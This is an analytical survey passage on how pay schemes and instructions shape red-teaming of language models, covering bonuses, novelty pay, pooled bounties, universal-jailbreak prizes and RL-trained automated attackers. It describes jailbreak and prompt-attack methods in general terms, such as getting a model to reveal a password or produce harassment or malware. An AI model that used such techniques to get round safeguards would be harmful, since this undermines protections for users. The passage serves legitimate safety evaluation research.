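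In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) paid workers $2.00 for each multiple-choice question and another $1.00 if it fooled the model. After three failed attempts, a worker could submit the question anyway and collect the base pay. These workers wrote generic questions, such as which of several statements is correct, more often than workers who had no model to beat. The questions that were hardest for models also began with "how many" more often, probably because workers easily learned that numbers fooled the model. The study shows that adversarial collection can also narrow the range of questions when the texts and format are different, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus either.

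Separating the effects of the goal, the feedback and the bonus would take more experimental groups. For instance, one group could have the goal and the feedback but only base pay, and another could have the goal and the bonus but learn the results only at the end. With 741 writers, Kaushik and colleagues probably had enough people to do this for one model. They list the incentive structure among the topics they would like to study next.

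### Why a flat rate favours cheap errors

Paying the same bonus for every accepted error gives testers a reason to submit mostly the errors that are easiest to find, because a surprising failure earns no more than the hundredth copy of a familiar one. All of these experiments paid this way, but organisers can pay extra for novelty.

The argument also depends on some errors taking longer to find than others. If an attempt takes t minutes, succeeds with probability h and passes the check with probability a, an accepted error takes t/(h × a) minutes on average. Kaushik and colleagues' counts imply that the success rate h alone differed by a factor of more than two between "what" and "when" questions.

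Testers must then be able to tell which errors are easy to produce. Live feedback makes this easy for broad categories, since a worker who writes dozens of questions will soon notice that questions about dates never fool the model. It's much harder for rare failures. In *Models in the Loop*, only 1.86% of adversarial questions produced a confirmed error, and each error took about 81 minutes of work. At that rate, a worker could write questions all day and have too few successes to see a pattern.

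Finally, testers have to act on what they learn, and the evidence here is that they do so only in part. A worker who cared only about the bonus would have almost entirely stopped asking BERT "when" questions, but the workers still wrote about 70% as many as the ordinary group. This may be because they had to write five questions about every passage, and an article's opening lines often contain more dates than anything else.

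A generous base rate protects workers from bad luck, but it also encourages them to hurry. Kaushik and colleagues' scheme paid 15 cents per question plus a 15-cent bonus if it fooled the model, or 15 × (1 + h) cents on average, where h is the chance of fooling it. Suppose a quick question takes 30 seconds and fools the model 10% of the time, while a careful one takes a minute and always fools it. The quick question earns 33 cents a minute and the careful one 30. Under this scheme, a question that takes more than twice as long as another can't earn more per minute, however often it fools the model. Without the base pay, the careful question would earn five times as much per minute as the quick one.

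A flat bonus tends to push red teamers towards questions that are quick to write and likely to cause an error. The effect is weaker when errors are rare or the base pay is large. If only 1.86% of questions succeed, a 15-cent bonus adds about a quarter of a cent to the expected pay for each question.

There is a good case for fixing easy-to-find errors first when users ask the kinds of questions that cause them, because those users will often run into the errors too. But an error can also be easy to find because the question is strange. One worker asked which number in a passage was one digit less than the largest number in it, although the instructions ruled out questions about the structure of the text. Checkers removed most questions like this, but a few ended up in the final data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, which would keep their questions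 closer to what people normally ask and give them less freedom to choose the type.

### Retraining the model between rounds

The argument holds only if easy errors stay easy to find. If the developers retrain the model on each batch of errors, a popular trick should work less often, and workers who want the bonus will have to find a new trick. Wallace and colleagues designed their twenty-round experiment partly to test this. They suspected that Kaushik and colleagues had found little benefit because their study collected only one round of data.

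Their results give some support to this idea. After the first four rounds, a model trained on ordinary sentences was still more accurate than those trained on adversarial ones, but its accuracy then levelled off while theirs kept rising. By the end, the adversarial sentences were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar than the ordinary ones, and contained fewer of the accidental patterns that let a model guess the label.

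The most useful comparison for judging the effect of pay is between the workers who faced the retrained model and those who faced the fixed one. Both groups had the same goal, feedback and bonus, but by the end the sentences written against the retrained model produced significantly better results. Workers therefore found more useful errors for the same bonus when retraining kept removing the easy ones.

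This doesn't overturn the findings of Kaushik and colleagues, who saw accuracy drop on datasets from other sources. Wallace and colleagues measured accuracy on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. Retraining a model twenty times would also be hard in most red-team exercises. At a weekend event, testers usually face the same model throughout, so the easiest way to fool it on the first morning may still be the easiest when the event ends.

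### Whether the errors make a fair test

Researchers also use adversarial errors to test and rank models, which was the main idea behind the Dynabench platform. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* that fixed tests stop being useful too soon. Models once took decades to match human scores on a benchmark, but by 2021 they often needed only a few years. They hypothesize that the field will progress faster if people collect data and evaluate models in one continuous process. Nie and colleagues had made a similar argument for their own dataset, saying that people can always collect another round if models master it.

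Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard tests were failing but reject this remedy. A test made of one model's errors leaves out whatever that model does well, even if those skills are essential to the task, so it wouldn't show whether a newer model had lost some of them. They also worry that such tests reward models that are "different without being better".

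Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 150 wrong, including 30 that A also missed. A is more accurate on the full set, but on a test made of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 70%.

Something like this happened in *Adversarial NLI*. In the third round, workers had to fool a version of RoBERTa, which scored 20.4% on that round's test. BERT, trained on the first two rounds, scored 33.4%. On an ordinary test of the same skill, RoBERTa was ahead, 91% to 86%. BERT did better on the third-round test because workers hadn't been trying to fool it, not because it was better at the task, since 33.4% is about what random guessing would give.

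Some of the errors depend on the particular copy of the model that workers attacked. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point. The original had answered all the collected questions wrong, but the new copies got almost 20% exactly right. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by switching at random between several copies of RoBERTa, which makes an error less likely to be specific to one copy. Switching doesn't help with weaknesses that all the copies share and other models lack.

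In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) examined the problem more directly by varying which model served as the adversary. Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for models in general, but the adversary's own performance fell the most. They saw the same pattern in *Adversarial NLI* and in the questions from *Beat the AI*. If a ranking includes the model that workers were paid to fool, that model is therefore at a disadvantage.

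There is still a good argument for hard examples, and part of it comes from Bowman and Dahl. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test questions. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. As models improve, a random sample of questions must be very large to tell them apart, because nearly all the models answer nearly all the questions correctly. Bowman and Dahl would rather use larger tests and make the questions harder through better design than select questions based on whether a model fails them.

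Dynabench meanwhile grew from a place to collect errors into a broader evaluation service. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a system that runs submitted models itself, so researchers don't have to rely on scores that developers report. It measures speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy, and lets people try out the uploaded models. *Dynatask* (2022) added a framework for setting up new tasks. These additions make such tests easier to run and their scores more reliable, but they don't address the objection that one model's errors are an unfair test of another.

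Bowman and Dahl accept one kind of adversarial test, a competition that compares how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. Each model would have its own attackers, so none would be tested on a set of its own past mistakes. Organisers would compare hit rates instead of scores on a fixed list of finds. The comparison would be fair only if the testers were equally skilled, had the same pay and feedback, and spent the same effort on each model. Even then, a flat bonus would draw testers to the errors that were easiest to find, so two models could tie even if one had a far worse weakness that took longer to find.

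## Rewards for novelty, severity and breadth

A flat bonus draws testers to the failures that are easiest to find, so organisers who want other kinds can try varying the bonus. They can pay more for findings that differ more from earlier ones (*novelty pay*), for more serious failures (*severity pay*), or for attacks that work more widely, for example on more forbidden requests (*breadth pay*).

In the earlier example, attempts at kind A succeed 20% of the time and attempts at kind B 2% of the time. Paying $1 for each success at A and $10 for each success at B would make an attempt at either worth the same on average. But to set those prices, organisers would have to know the success rates, which they are running the exercise to learn.

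In theory, paying for novelty splits testers' effort evenly between kinds of find, even if the organisers don't know the hit rates. Suppose the first find of each kind pays $1, the second pays 50 cents, and the kth pays 1/k dollars. If 20% of attempts at kind A succeed and 2% of attempts at kind B do, testers who know these rates start with A. After ten finds there, the eleventh would pay 9 cents, so another attempt at A is worth about 1.8 cents. A first find in B still pays $1, so an attempt at B is worth 2 cents and the testers switch. From then on, they move between the two to keep the expected pay per attempt roughly equal. Finds therefore build up in proportion to the hit rates, which takes about the same number of attempts at each kind.

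This works only if someone can decide which finds are of the same kind, and if testers know the odds and act on them.

### Paying for confident mistakes

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) used an early form of severity pay to test a program that screened web pages for advertisers who did not want to appear beside hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the program is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed. Those 20,000 will also include about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged as hateful.

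A common shortcut is to check the pages where the program's confidence is lowest. This finds more errors, but the owner already had reason to doubt those decisions. Attenberg and colleagues wanted the errors the program made with high confidence, so they asked Mechanical Turk workers to find them.

The task went through several designs. At first, workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the program misclassified. Other people checked the pages, which took minutes to hours, so workers could not tell how they were doing. The researchers then showed workers the program's classification immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the program had flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and claimed that every classification was wrong.

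The researchers dealt with this by splitting the job into two tasks, one of which accepted only offensive pages that the program had labeled harmless. They also made the bonus proportional to the program's confidence in its mistake. A mistake at near-total confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% confidence earned less.

The researchers also had people check a sample of pages spread evenly across the program's confidence levels. The program had misclassified 9% of the sampled pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content, compared with 27% and just over 25% of the pages that workers submitted. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been completely confident that the page was harmless, whereas the errors in the sample were mostly near misses. The errors that workers found also had enough in common for a new model to learn to classify them, which suggests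 that they were systematic flaws more than oddities.

The error rates aren't directly comparable, because workers could see the program's verdict on a page before deciding whether to submit it. It's also unclear how much the graded bonus contributed, because no group did the final version of the task for a flat 50 cents, and splitting the job in two had already ruled out the easy errors.

Measuring severity by the program's confidence lets a computer set the reward immediately. But confidence shows how much an error should surprise the program's owner, and a surprising error may do little harm. Under this rule, a high-confidence mistake about a mild insult pays more than a low-confidence one about a call to violence.

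Vandenhof and Law, in *Contradict the Machine*, gave workers more guidance. They approximated the model's confident predictions with a set of simple rules, showed these to workers and challenged them to find cases that broke the rules. Workers then at least know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from the size of a reward.

### Two experiments with novelty pay

The most direct evidence on paying for novelty comes from two randomised experiments. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes them, but it is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some of its tables. A chapter of Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives a fuller account that keeps the main result and corrects some details.

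The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and another 554 in July through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant chatted three times with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model the team chose for its loose safeguards, and tried to get it to produce harassing text. They could use any topic or approach.

Software scored each reply within moments. A moderation tool from OpenAI rated how harassing the reply was, from 0 to 1. To score novelty, the software converted the reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measured the distance to the closest earlier reply from anyone in the same experimental group. A reply close to an earlier one scored near 0, and a very different one near 1. The comparison excluded replies from the tester's current chat, so testers could keep working on one idea without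 lowering their novelty score.

Only the best reply in each chat earned a bonus. The control group saw only the harassment score, and their pay was:

fixed payment + bonus × harassment

The novelty group saw both scores, and their pay was:

fixed payment + bonus × harassment × novelty

In April, the novelty score in the pay formula ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could never earn more than the control group for the same reply. In July, the researchers changed the range to 1 to 2, so the novelty group could never earn less. If novelty pay had the same effect both times, the difference in earnings probably did not cause it.

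Suppose that the full bonus is £1, a reply scores 0.8 for harassment, and the July rescaling simply added 1 to the novelty score. The bonuses would be:

| Novelty of the reply | Control group | Novelty group, April | Novelty group, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (close to an earlier reply) | 80p | 8p | 88p |
| 0.4 (about average) | 80p | 32p | £1.12 |

Raising novelty from 0.1 to 0.4 added 24p in both April and July, but the reward for harassment changed. In April, the novelty group earned less than half as much as the control group for making a typical reply more harassing. In July, the novelty group earned more than the control group for the same change.

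The researchers had predicted that the novelty group would do better on the combined score, harassment multiplied by novelty. It did worse both times.

| Average score | April, control | April, novelty pay | July, control | July, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty (0 to 1) | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

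For the combined score, the p-values are 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July. These come from one-sided tests of whether the control group did better, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Two-sided tests, which are fairer for an unexpected result, give 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both results significant, although the two-sided July value misses the usual 5% threshold. Two results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. If the samples are independent, a standard way of combining them gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008.

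Paying for novelty made people's messages more varied in meaning, but only by about 0.3% in April and 0.2% in July. The model's replies were no more novel.

### Why the combined score fell

If paying testers for novelty works, harassment should drop somewhat, because testers who move on from the easiest failures succeed less often. Organisers might gladly accept that in exchange for finding other kinds of failure. But in these experiments, harassment fell by more than a fifth and novelty hardly rose.

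Lower effort might explain part of the April result. The 2025 draft reported no significant difference in how many messages the groups sent, but Walter later found that the novelty group sent fewer in April, 8.5 per chat compared with 9.3. In July, when novelty pay was more generous, the two groups sent about the same number, but the combined score still fell.

Walter thinks people struggled to pursue two goals at once. As evidence, he finds that the novelty group drew less harassment from the model even when they used the same general approaches as the control group. The novelty score also gave testers little help, because it showed how unusual the latest reply was but not which topics were unexplored. He suggests showing testers a map of what others have found, or having them explore first and pursue severity afterwards.

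Novelty pay looks better if one counts only replies above a minimum harassment score. Among replies scoring at least 0.5, average novelty was 0.425 with novelty pay and 0.406 without it in April, and 0.419 and 0.403 in July. Walter concludes that organisers should set a quality threshold before they pay for novelty. The experiments did not test this advice, though it is sensible. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the testers who passed the threshold in each group may have differed in skill. Paying for novelty only above a threshold would also change how testers behave.

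The control group's pay rose with the harassment score, so it was a form of severity pay. The experiments therefore show that adding novelty to severity pay did not help these testers, who were members of the public attacking a weak model. They don't show that novelty pay is worse than a fixed sum per find, because neither group was paid that way. They also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of seeing a novelty score, which only the novelty group saw.

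The 2025 draft has one encouraging result for novelty pay. In April, each pound of bonuses bought more of the combined score from the novelty group than from the control group. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that this partly reflects the payment formula, and some algebra suggests that the formula could explain all of it. With a £1 bonus, the April novelty group earned their combined score in pounds, so £1 always bought one unit. The control group earned their harassment score in pounds, so at a novelty of 0.4, £1 bought only 0.4 units. This difference would appear even if both groups had typed identical messages.

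In July, the formula had the opposite effect. The novelty group earned harassment × (1 + novelty). At a novelty of 0.4, £1 therefore bought 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29 units, compared with 0.4 from the control group. The draft reports that novelty pay was less efficient in July.

### Splitting a bounty among those who succeed

Organisers can also base the reward on how many testers succeed. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI when they tested whether a model would follow its operator's rules after a user told it to break them. They hired 127 remote workers across the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs. The workers attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version with extra training, and that version with a monitor checking its replies.

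Each worker got ten assignments, each pairing one of the three systems with one of 19 types of task, such as getting the system to reveal a password. The researchers put $30 per worker into a shared bounty for each pairing, and the workers who succeeded split it. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. A worker who was the only one to succeed would get all of it, and if everyone succeeded and the split was equal, each would get $30.

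Suppose each of the 17 workers succeeds independently with probability q. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^17, and then the whole $510 goes out. Each worker's expected bounty is therefore:

$30 × (1 − (1 − q)^17)

Dividing this by q gives the average payment per success. The table uses the success rates Guo and colleagues measured. It treats all tasks on a system as equally hard, which they surely weren't.

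| System | Assignments that succeeded | Average attempts per assignment | Expected payment for a success | Expected bounty per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | $83 | $30 |
| With extra training | 11.7% | 52 | $225 | $26 |
| With extra training and a monitor | 7.1% | 43 | $302 | $21 |

A success against the best-defended system pays more than three times as much as one against the original model, even though the researchers did not have to guess the difficulty beforehand. With a flat bounty of $83 per success, an assignment on the best-defended system would have paid only about $6 on average.

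Guo and colleagues interpret the higher number of attempts on the stronger systems as a sign of more effort. They may be right, but people who stop once they succeed will also make fewer attempts on an easy target. The study had no comparison group with a flat bounty.

The pool also gives workers a reason to keep their methods to themselves, since helping a colleague shrinks their own share. Guo and colleagues wanted this, because shared attacks would have made individual workers look more capable than they were. Such secrecy would be a drawback in an exercise meant to find as many failures as possible. Two workers who break the same system on the same task split the money whether their attacks are identical or completely different, so the pool doesn't reward variety within that pairing either.

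The researchers also assigned the tasks, so the bounty affected how hard workers tried but not which tasks they attempted. If workers had chosen their own tasks, they would have had to guess which ones others would find difficult.

### One large prize for a universal jailbreak

A *universal jailbreak* is a single attack that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI offers $50,000 for one, which is a large reward for breadth. This makes sense because such an attack lets an unskilled person misuse the model in many ways, and the developer may be able to fix many vulnerabilities at once.

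Large prizes of this kind discourage narrower finds. Suppose the rules require one prompt to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and a tester's prompt has an independent 90% chance of working on each. It will get all ten answers only about 35% of the time. A tester stuck at nine earns nothing and has a reason to keep the prompt private while working on the tenth. Someone who can reliably get only one answer has no reason to enter, even if that answer is the most dangerous. If only the first winner gets paid, a second universal jailbreak also earns nothing, even if it works in a completely different way.

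The risk also affects who takes part. If 40 hours of work give a 1% chance at $50,000, the expected pay is $500, or $12.50 an hour. But 99 out of 100 such testers earn nothing, so the prize suits people who can afford that or who would enjoy the search anyway. A worker on GPT-5-Mini in the pooled scheme had a smaller expected reward for each assignment but more than a one in three chance of receiving a reward.

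An unclaimed prize is some evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if 100 equally capable people make a serious attempt and all fail, the chance that another such person would succeed is probably below 3%. But that estimate covers only universal jailbreaks. Dozens of entrants might have had prompts that worked on eight or nine questions, and readers would know only if the organisers collected and published partial results. Smaller payments for partial success would give testers a reason to submit those prompts.

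### Automated attackers

Many developers now train one model to attack another, usually by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, software scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring prompts more likely in the next batch. This score, called the *reward*, serves as an incentive, as a bounty does for human red teamers.

A reward for success alone works much like a flat bonus. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had an attacker write 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. A prompt scored 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The training method then compared each score r with the average of its group of 16:

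advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success that resembles the other three gets the same +1.7 as one unlike anything the attacker has tried before. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

Tava ran this training three times, retraining the target model along the way to refuse the attacks that had worked. On a separate set of 26 requests, the attacker's first prompt succeeded at most 4% of the time before training and between 58% and 85% afterwards. The prompts the attacker wrote for any one request also became more alike, with their average distance in meaning falling by 37% to 39%. In one run, a single general approach accounted for 79% of the successes at the end.

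Part of this decline may come from the measurement, because the prompts grew longer during training and longer prompts tend to score as more similar. Among prompts of comparable length, the decline was closer to 30%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the findings look somewhat more certain than they are. But the decline was large in all three runs, and it reproduced an earlier result in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where the attackers also settled on a few ways of framing their requests.

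In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether the attacker's range narrowed because retraining the target blocked most approaches. Tava compared a target that kept learning with one that never changed. After 12 training updates, the spread of the attacker's attempts had fallen by 50% against the fixed target and only 11% against the learning target. After 24 updates, it had fallen by 48% against the fixed target and 45% against the learning target. Retraining the target therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it, though Tava ran each condition only once and each round of retraining was brief.

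This partly agrees with Wallace and colleagues' finding that human workers produced more useful errors when retraining kept removing the easy ones. It also suggests that a short exercise could make the benefit seem longer-lasting than it is.

The follow-up points to the reward as the likely source. Prompts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, so training kept favouring them. By the end, more than 80% of the prompts in both conditions began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded about 60% of the time, and prompts with other openings about half the time. The attacker had nearly abandoned approaches that were only slightly worse, much as testers who care only about money would abandon an option that paid slightly less.

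### Rewarding variety in a model

An obvious remedy is to reward variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the attacker for choosing words less predictably. It made the attacks slightly more diverse, but they found it hard to tune. Other published remedies did not help. The researchers think this is because these methods act on individual words, while the attacker loses variety in its choice of strategy.

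Tava's follow-up supports this. Prompts for the same request shared very few three-word phrases at the start of training, and this overlap barely changed as their meanings converged. An attacker can evidently keep rewording the same idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding strategies that differ from recent ones, or varying the attacker's instructions during training, but they tested neither.

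As with models, the novelty score used to pay people measured something other than what the organisers most needed to vary. In Walter's analysis, the average novelty score was between 0.33 and 0.43 whichever general approach a tester used, while harassment varied a great deal between approaches. A tester who invented a new way past the safeguards would have earned little extra for novelty unless the model's reply was also about something new.

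### How far the comparison with people holds

People and trained attackers can exploit the same kind of loophole. Guo and colleagues, who also used automated attackers, deliberately kept the underlying tasks easy. Otherwise, they explain, an attacker could win by making the task harder, for instance by turning a simple counting problem into one with thousands of words. The target would then fail for a reason unrelated to following rules. Similarly, the workers who brought Attenberg and colleagues harmless pages instead of hateful ones had found the easiest error that qualified for payment.

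But people seem to narrow their search less. Workers in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues kept asking questions about dates even though those questions rarely earned a bonus. In both novelty experiments, the control group had no financial reason to vary its attacks, yet the replies it got were about as novel as those of the group that had one.

The amount of practice may explain much of this. Each of Tava's main training runs produced 36,864 attacks, and every update changed how the attacker wrote all its later prompts. A participant in the novelty experiments sent fewer than 30 messages and never saw what worked for anyone else. Five hundred people also start with more varied ideas than an automated attacker, which usually starts as a single model. Professional testers who work full time and share their methods are probably more like an automated attacker than a crowd of strangers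 is, but none of these studies tested them.

Novelty rewards also create different difficulties for people and models. Walter attributes the difficulty for people to divided attention, which is not an obvious problem for a model trained on a single number. With a model, the designer has to decide how much weight to give variety, and too much would favour prompts that are unusual but useless.

Organisers can avoid measuring novelty by assigning the targets, as Guo and colleagues did with their workers. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, do the same with an automated attacker. They point out that a model rewarded by an ordinary safety classifier might learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can recognise many other harms. So they give the attacker a specific goal in each instruction, such as getting the target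 model to write malware, and have a second model judge the result against criteria written for that goal. The attacker gets a low reward for output that contains no usable attack, slightly more for an attack that fails, and a high reward for one that succeeds. If the judge applies the criteria correctly, the attacker can't earn the high reward for malware by eliciting profanity. But it may still attack every goal in the same way, and it will miss any harm that nobody included among the goals.

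## What the instructions say

People who write instructions for a red-team exercise choose what kind of harm to ask for and how precisely to name it. They can ask for "physical harm" in general or for directions for making one particular poison. They also choose how long the instructions are, whether to include examples or definitions, and whether to list things that testers must not do.

In the formula for finds, the effort share depends mostly on which harm testers are told to look for. Testers told to look for cultural stereotypes will rarely try to elicit malware. The way the instructions are written can also shift effort if testers imitate the examples, and it can raise the hit rate if testers learn a better way to attack from them.

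Psychologists call it a *framing effect* when people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most people chose a programme that would save 200 for certain, but most rejected the same programme when told that 400 would die. Feffer and colleagues apply the term to red-team instructions but use it more loosely, because many of the changes they study alter the request itself.

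Organisers who ask about different harms, such as self-harm and copyright, can be expected to get different lists of problems. For anyone judging the evidence, it would be more worrying if two organisers asked about the same harm and got different lists because one had added an example to the instructions.

### Questions instead of swearing

In an early study at Facebook, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations, each 14 turns long.

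They also wrote new instructions, which suggested that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using profanity. When workers had these instructions, the bots gave more unsafe replies, although the workers' own messages became less offensive.

That combination seems odd, because offensive messages generally worked better. Over the whole collection, bots replied unsafely to about a third of offensive messages and to only 12.9% of safe ones. If the new instructions had only cut the share of offensive messages from 60% to 40% (made-up figures), unsafe replies would have fallen from about 25% to 21%. Unsafe replies rose, so something else must have changed too, most likely the content of the messages. A polite question about whether some group of people is less intelligent is a different attack from a polite question about football, even though neither contains swearing.

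Swearing may have been a poor method because some of the bots had a filter that changed the subject when it detected offensive language in either the user's message or the bot's reply. A worker who swore at one of these bots would often have triggered the filter. The basic bot's replies were offensive 29.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the same bot with a standard filter.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. Xu and colleagues warn against using the raw rates to rank their bots, because workers' skill and experience varied over the collection period. Comparisons between old and new instructions have the same problem, since workers who receive a new text later in a project may also be better at the task by then, or only the keener ones may have stayed. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to assign workers at random to the old and new texts during the same weeks.

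Anthropic gave workers much the same advice in its 2022 exercise, encouraging them to ask open questions on sensitive topics rather than try to elicit "obvious profanities". This is probably good advice for finding subtle failures. But if the resulting data contain little profanity, readers can't conclude that the model seldom swears, because Anthropic had asked workers to focus on other failures.

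### Workers who copy the examples

Organisers include examples to show what a good attempt looks like, but workers may imitate them more closely than organisers intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples, such as questions that begin with "How long". On average, 72.7% of the examples shared this pattern, as did 60.5% of the items that workers then wrote.

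One of the datasets tests whether a model knows how long events usually last. All three examples in its instructions asked "How long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although the same question can be worded in other ways, such as "For how much time" or "What was the duration". In another dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for a name, as did about 59% of the workers' questions.

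Some of these patterns may just be ordinary English. In one dataset, only one of the seven examples began with "What" and a verb such as "is" or "did", yet about 40% of the questions had that form. This is probably because people often start questions with "What is", although Parmar and colleagues interpret cases like this as workers amplifying a pattern from the instructions. In another dataset, the dominant pattern appeared in 74% of the training questions but only 21% of the test questions, so something other than the examples affected what workers wrote.

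The better evidence comes from two of the datasets, for which some workers saw instructions with examples and others saw instructions without them. The dominant pattern was substantially less common among workers who saw no examples. Ordinary English usage can't easily explain this difference, because both groups were writing in English.

Copying of this kind can affect what a model learns and how good it looks. On a dataset of numerical questions, a model trained only on items with the dominant pattern scored 75.7 on similar test items and 31.8 on the rest. Training on the full variety of items removed this gap. Across seven datasets, models trained on everything still did better on items that matched the pattern, by 4 points for smaller models and 1.4 for larger ones. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the trend with size suggests that stronger models are less affected. But a company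 that trains its model to refuse attacks resembling its own examples should at least test the model on attacks that don't resemble them.

Most of the test questions the workers wrote had nothing to do with harm. Red teamers working for a bounty have as much reason to repeat an example that works as to abandon one that fails. Either way, adding more examples may not be enough. The five datasets in which the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random sample, so that workers who copy don't all copy the same thing.

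### How 228 exercises differ

Red-team instructions vary much more than these word patterns. The review by Feffer and colleagues covers 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and identifies thirteen ways in which they differ. Five of these concern the task and how organisers describe it:

- how specifically they name the area of risk
- the length of the text
- whether it contains examples
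- whether it defines the harm
- what testers may and may not do.

The other eight have more to do with the surrounding exercise: the testers' expertise, the system under test and how testers reach it, the testers' role, the evaluation method, the report format, limits on time and resources, whether everyone works at the same time, and incentives.

Red-teaming instructions vary widely in nearly every respect. Anthropic asked workers to make the AI "behave badly", while other organisers supplied a list of harms with a definition for each. One automated attacker received little more than the opening of a list of questions, and another received more than 500 words. Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same class of harm but give testers almost entirely different instructions.

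Bans can remove a whole class of attempts. Meta capped workers' messages at 30 words in one exercise, so nobody could try an attack that needed a long prompt. The security company Gray Swan let professional testers do almost anything to a computer network except destructive acts such as deleting data. It asked them to document whether a destructive attack would be feasible, so that the weakness would be recorded without any damage. Instructions for automated attackers, by contrast, tend to state that no legal or ethical limits apply, because the attacking model might otherwise refuse.

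### Simulating 45 sets of instructions

A review of instructions can't show what effect their differences have, so Feffer and colleagues ran simulations in which a language model played the tester. They started with five real sets of instructions written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set to target harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm.

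It did this at three levels of precision. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm". The middle version named loss of life, and the most precise one added step-by-step instructions for making ricin, a poison, as its example. Five texts, three harms and three levels of precision make 45 sets of instructions.

The same small model then wrote 100 attacks from each set. Most failed at first, so the model refined them with a standard automatic procedure. Across five target models, this came to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable result. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, refinement method and judge stayed the same throughout.

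| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad harm | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Subcategory of harm | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Subcategory with a specific case | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| With examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
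| Without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four properties were statistically significant predictors of success. The largest difference was for examples. The success rate was about 50% higher when the text included them, and it was lower when the text included definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition draws attention to the harm and may prompt a refusal. They think a short text lets the attacker use what it already knows and a long one provides useful material, while a medium-length one restricts the attacker without helping enough. These explanations are plausible, but the simulations didn't test them.

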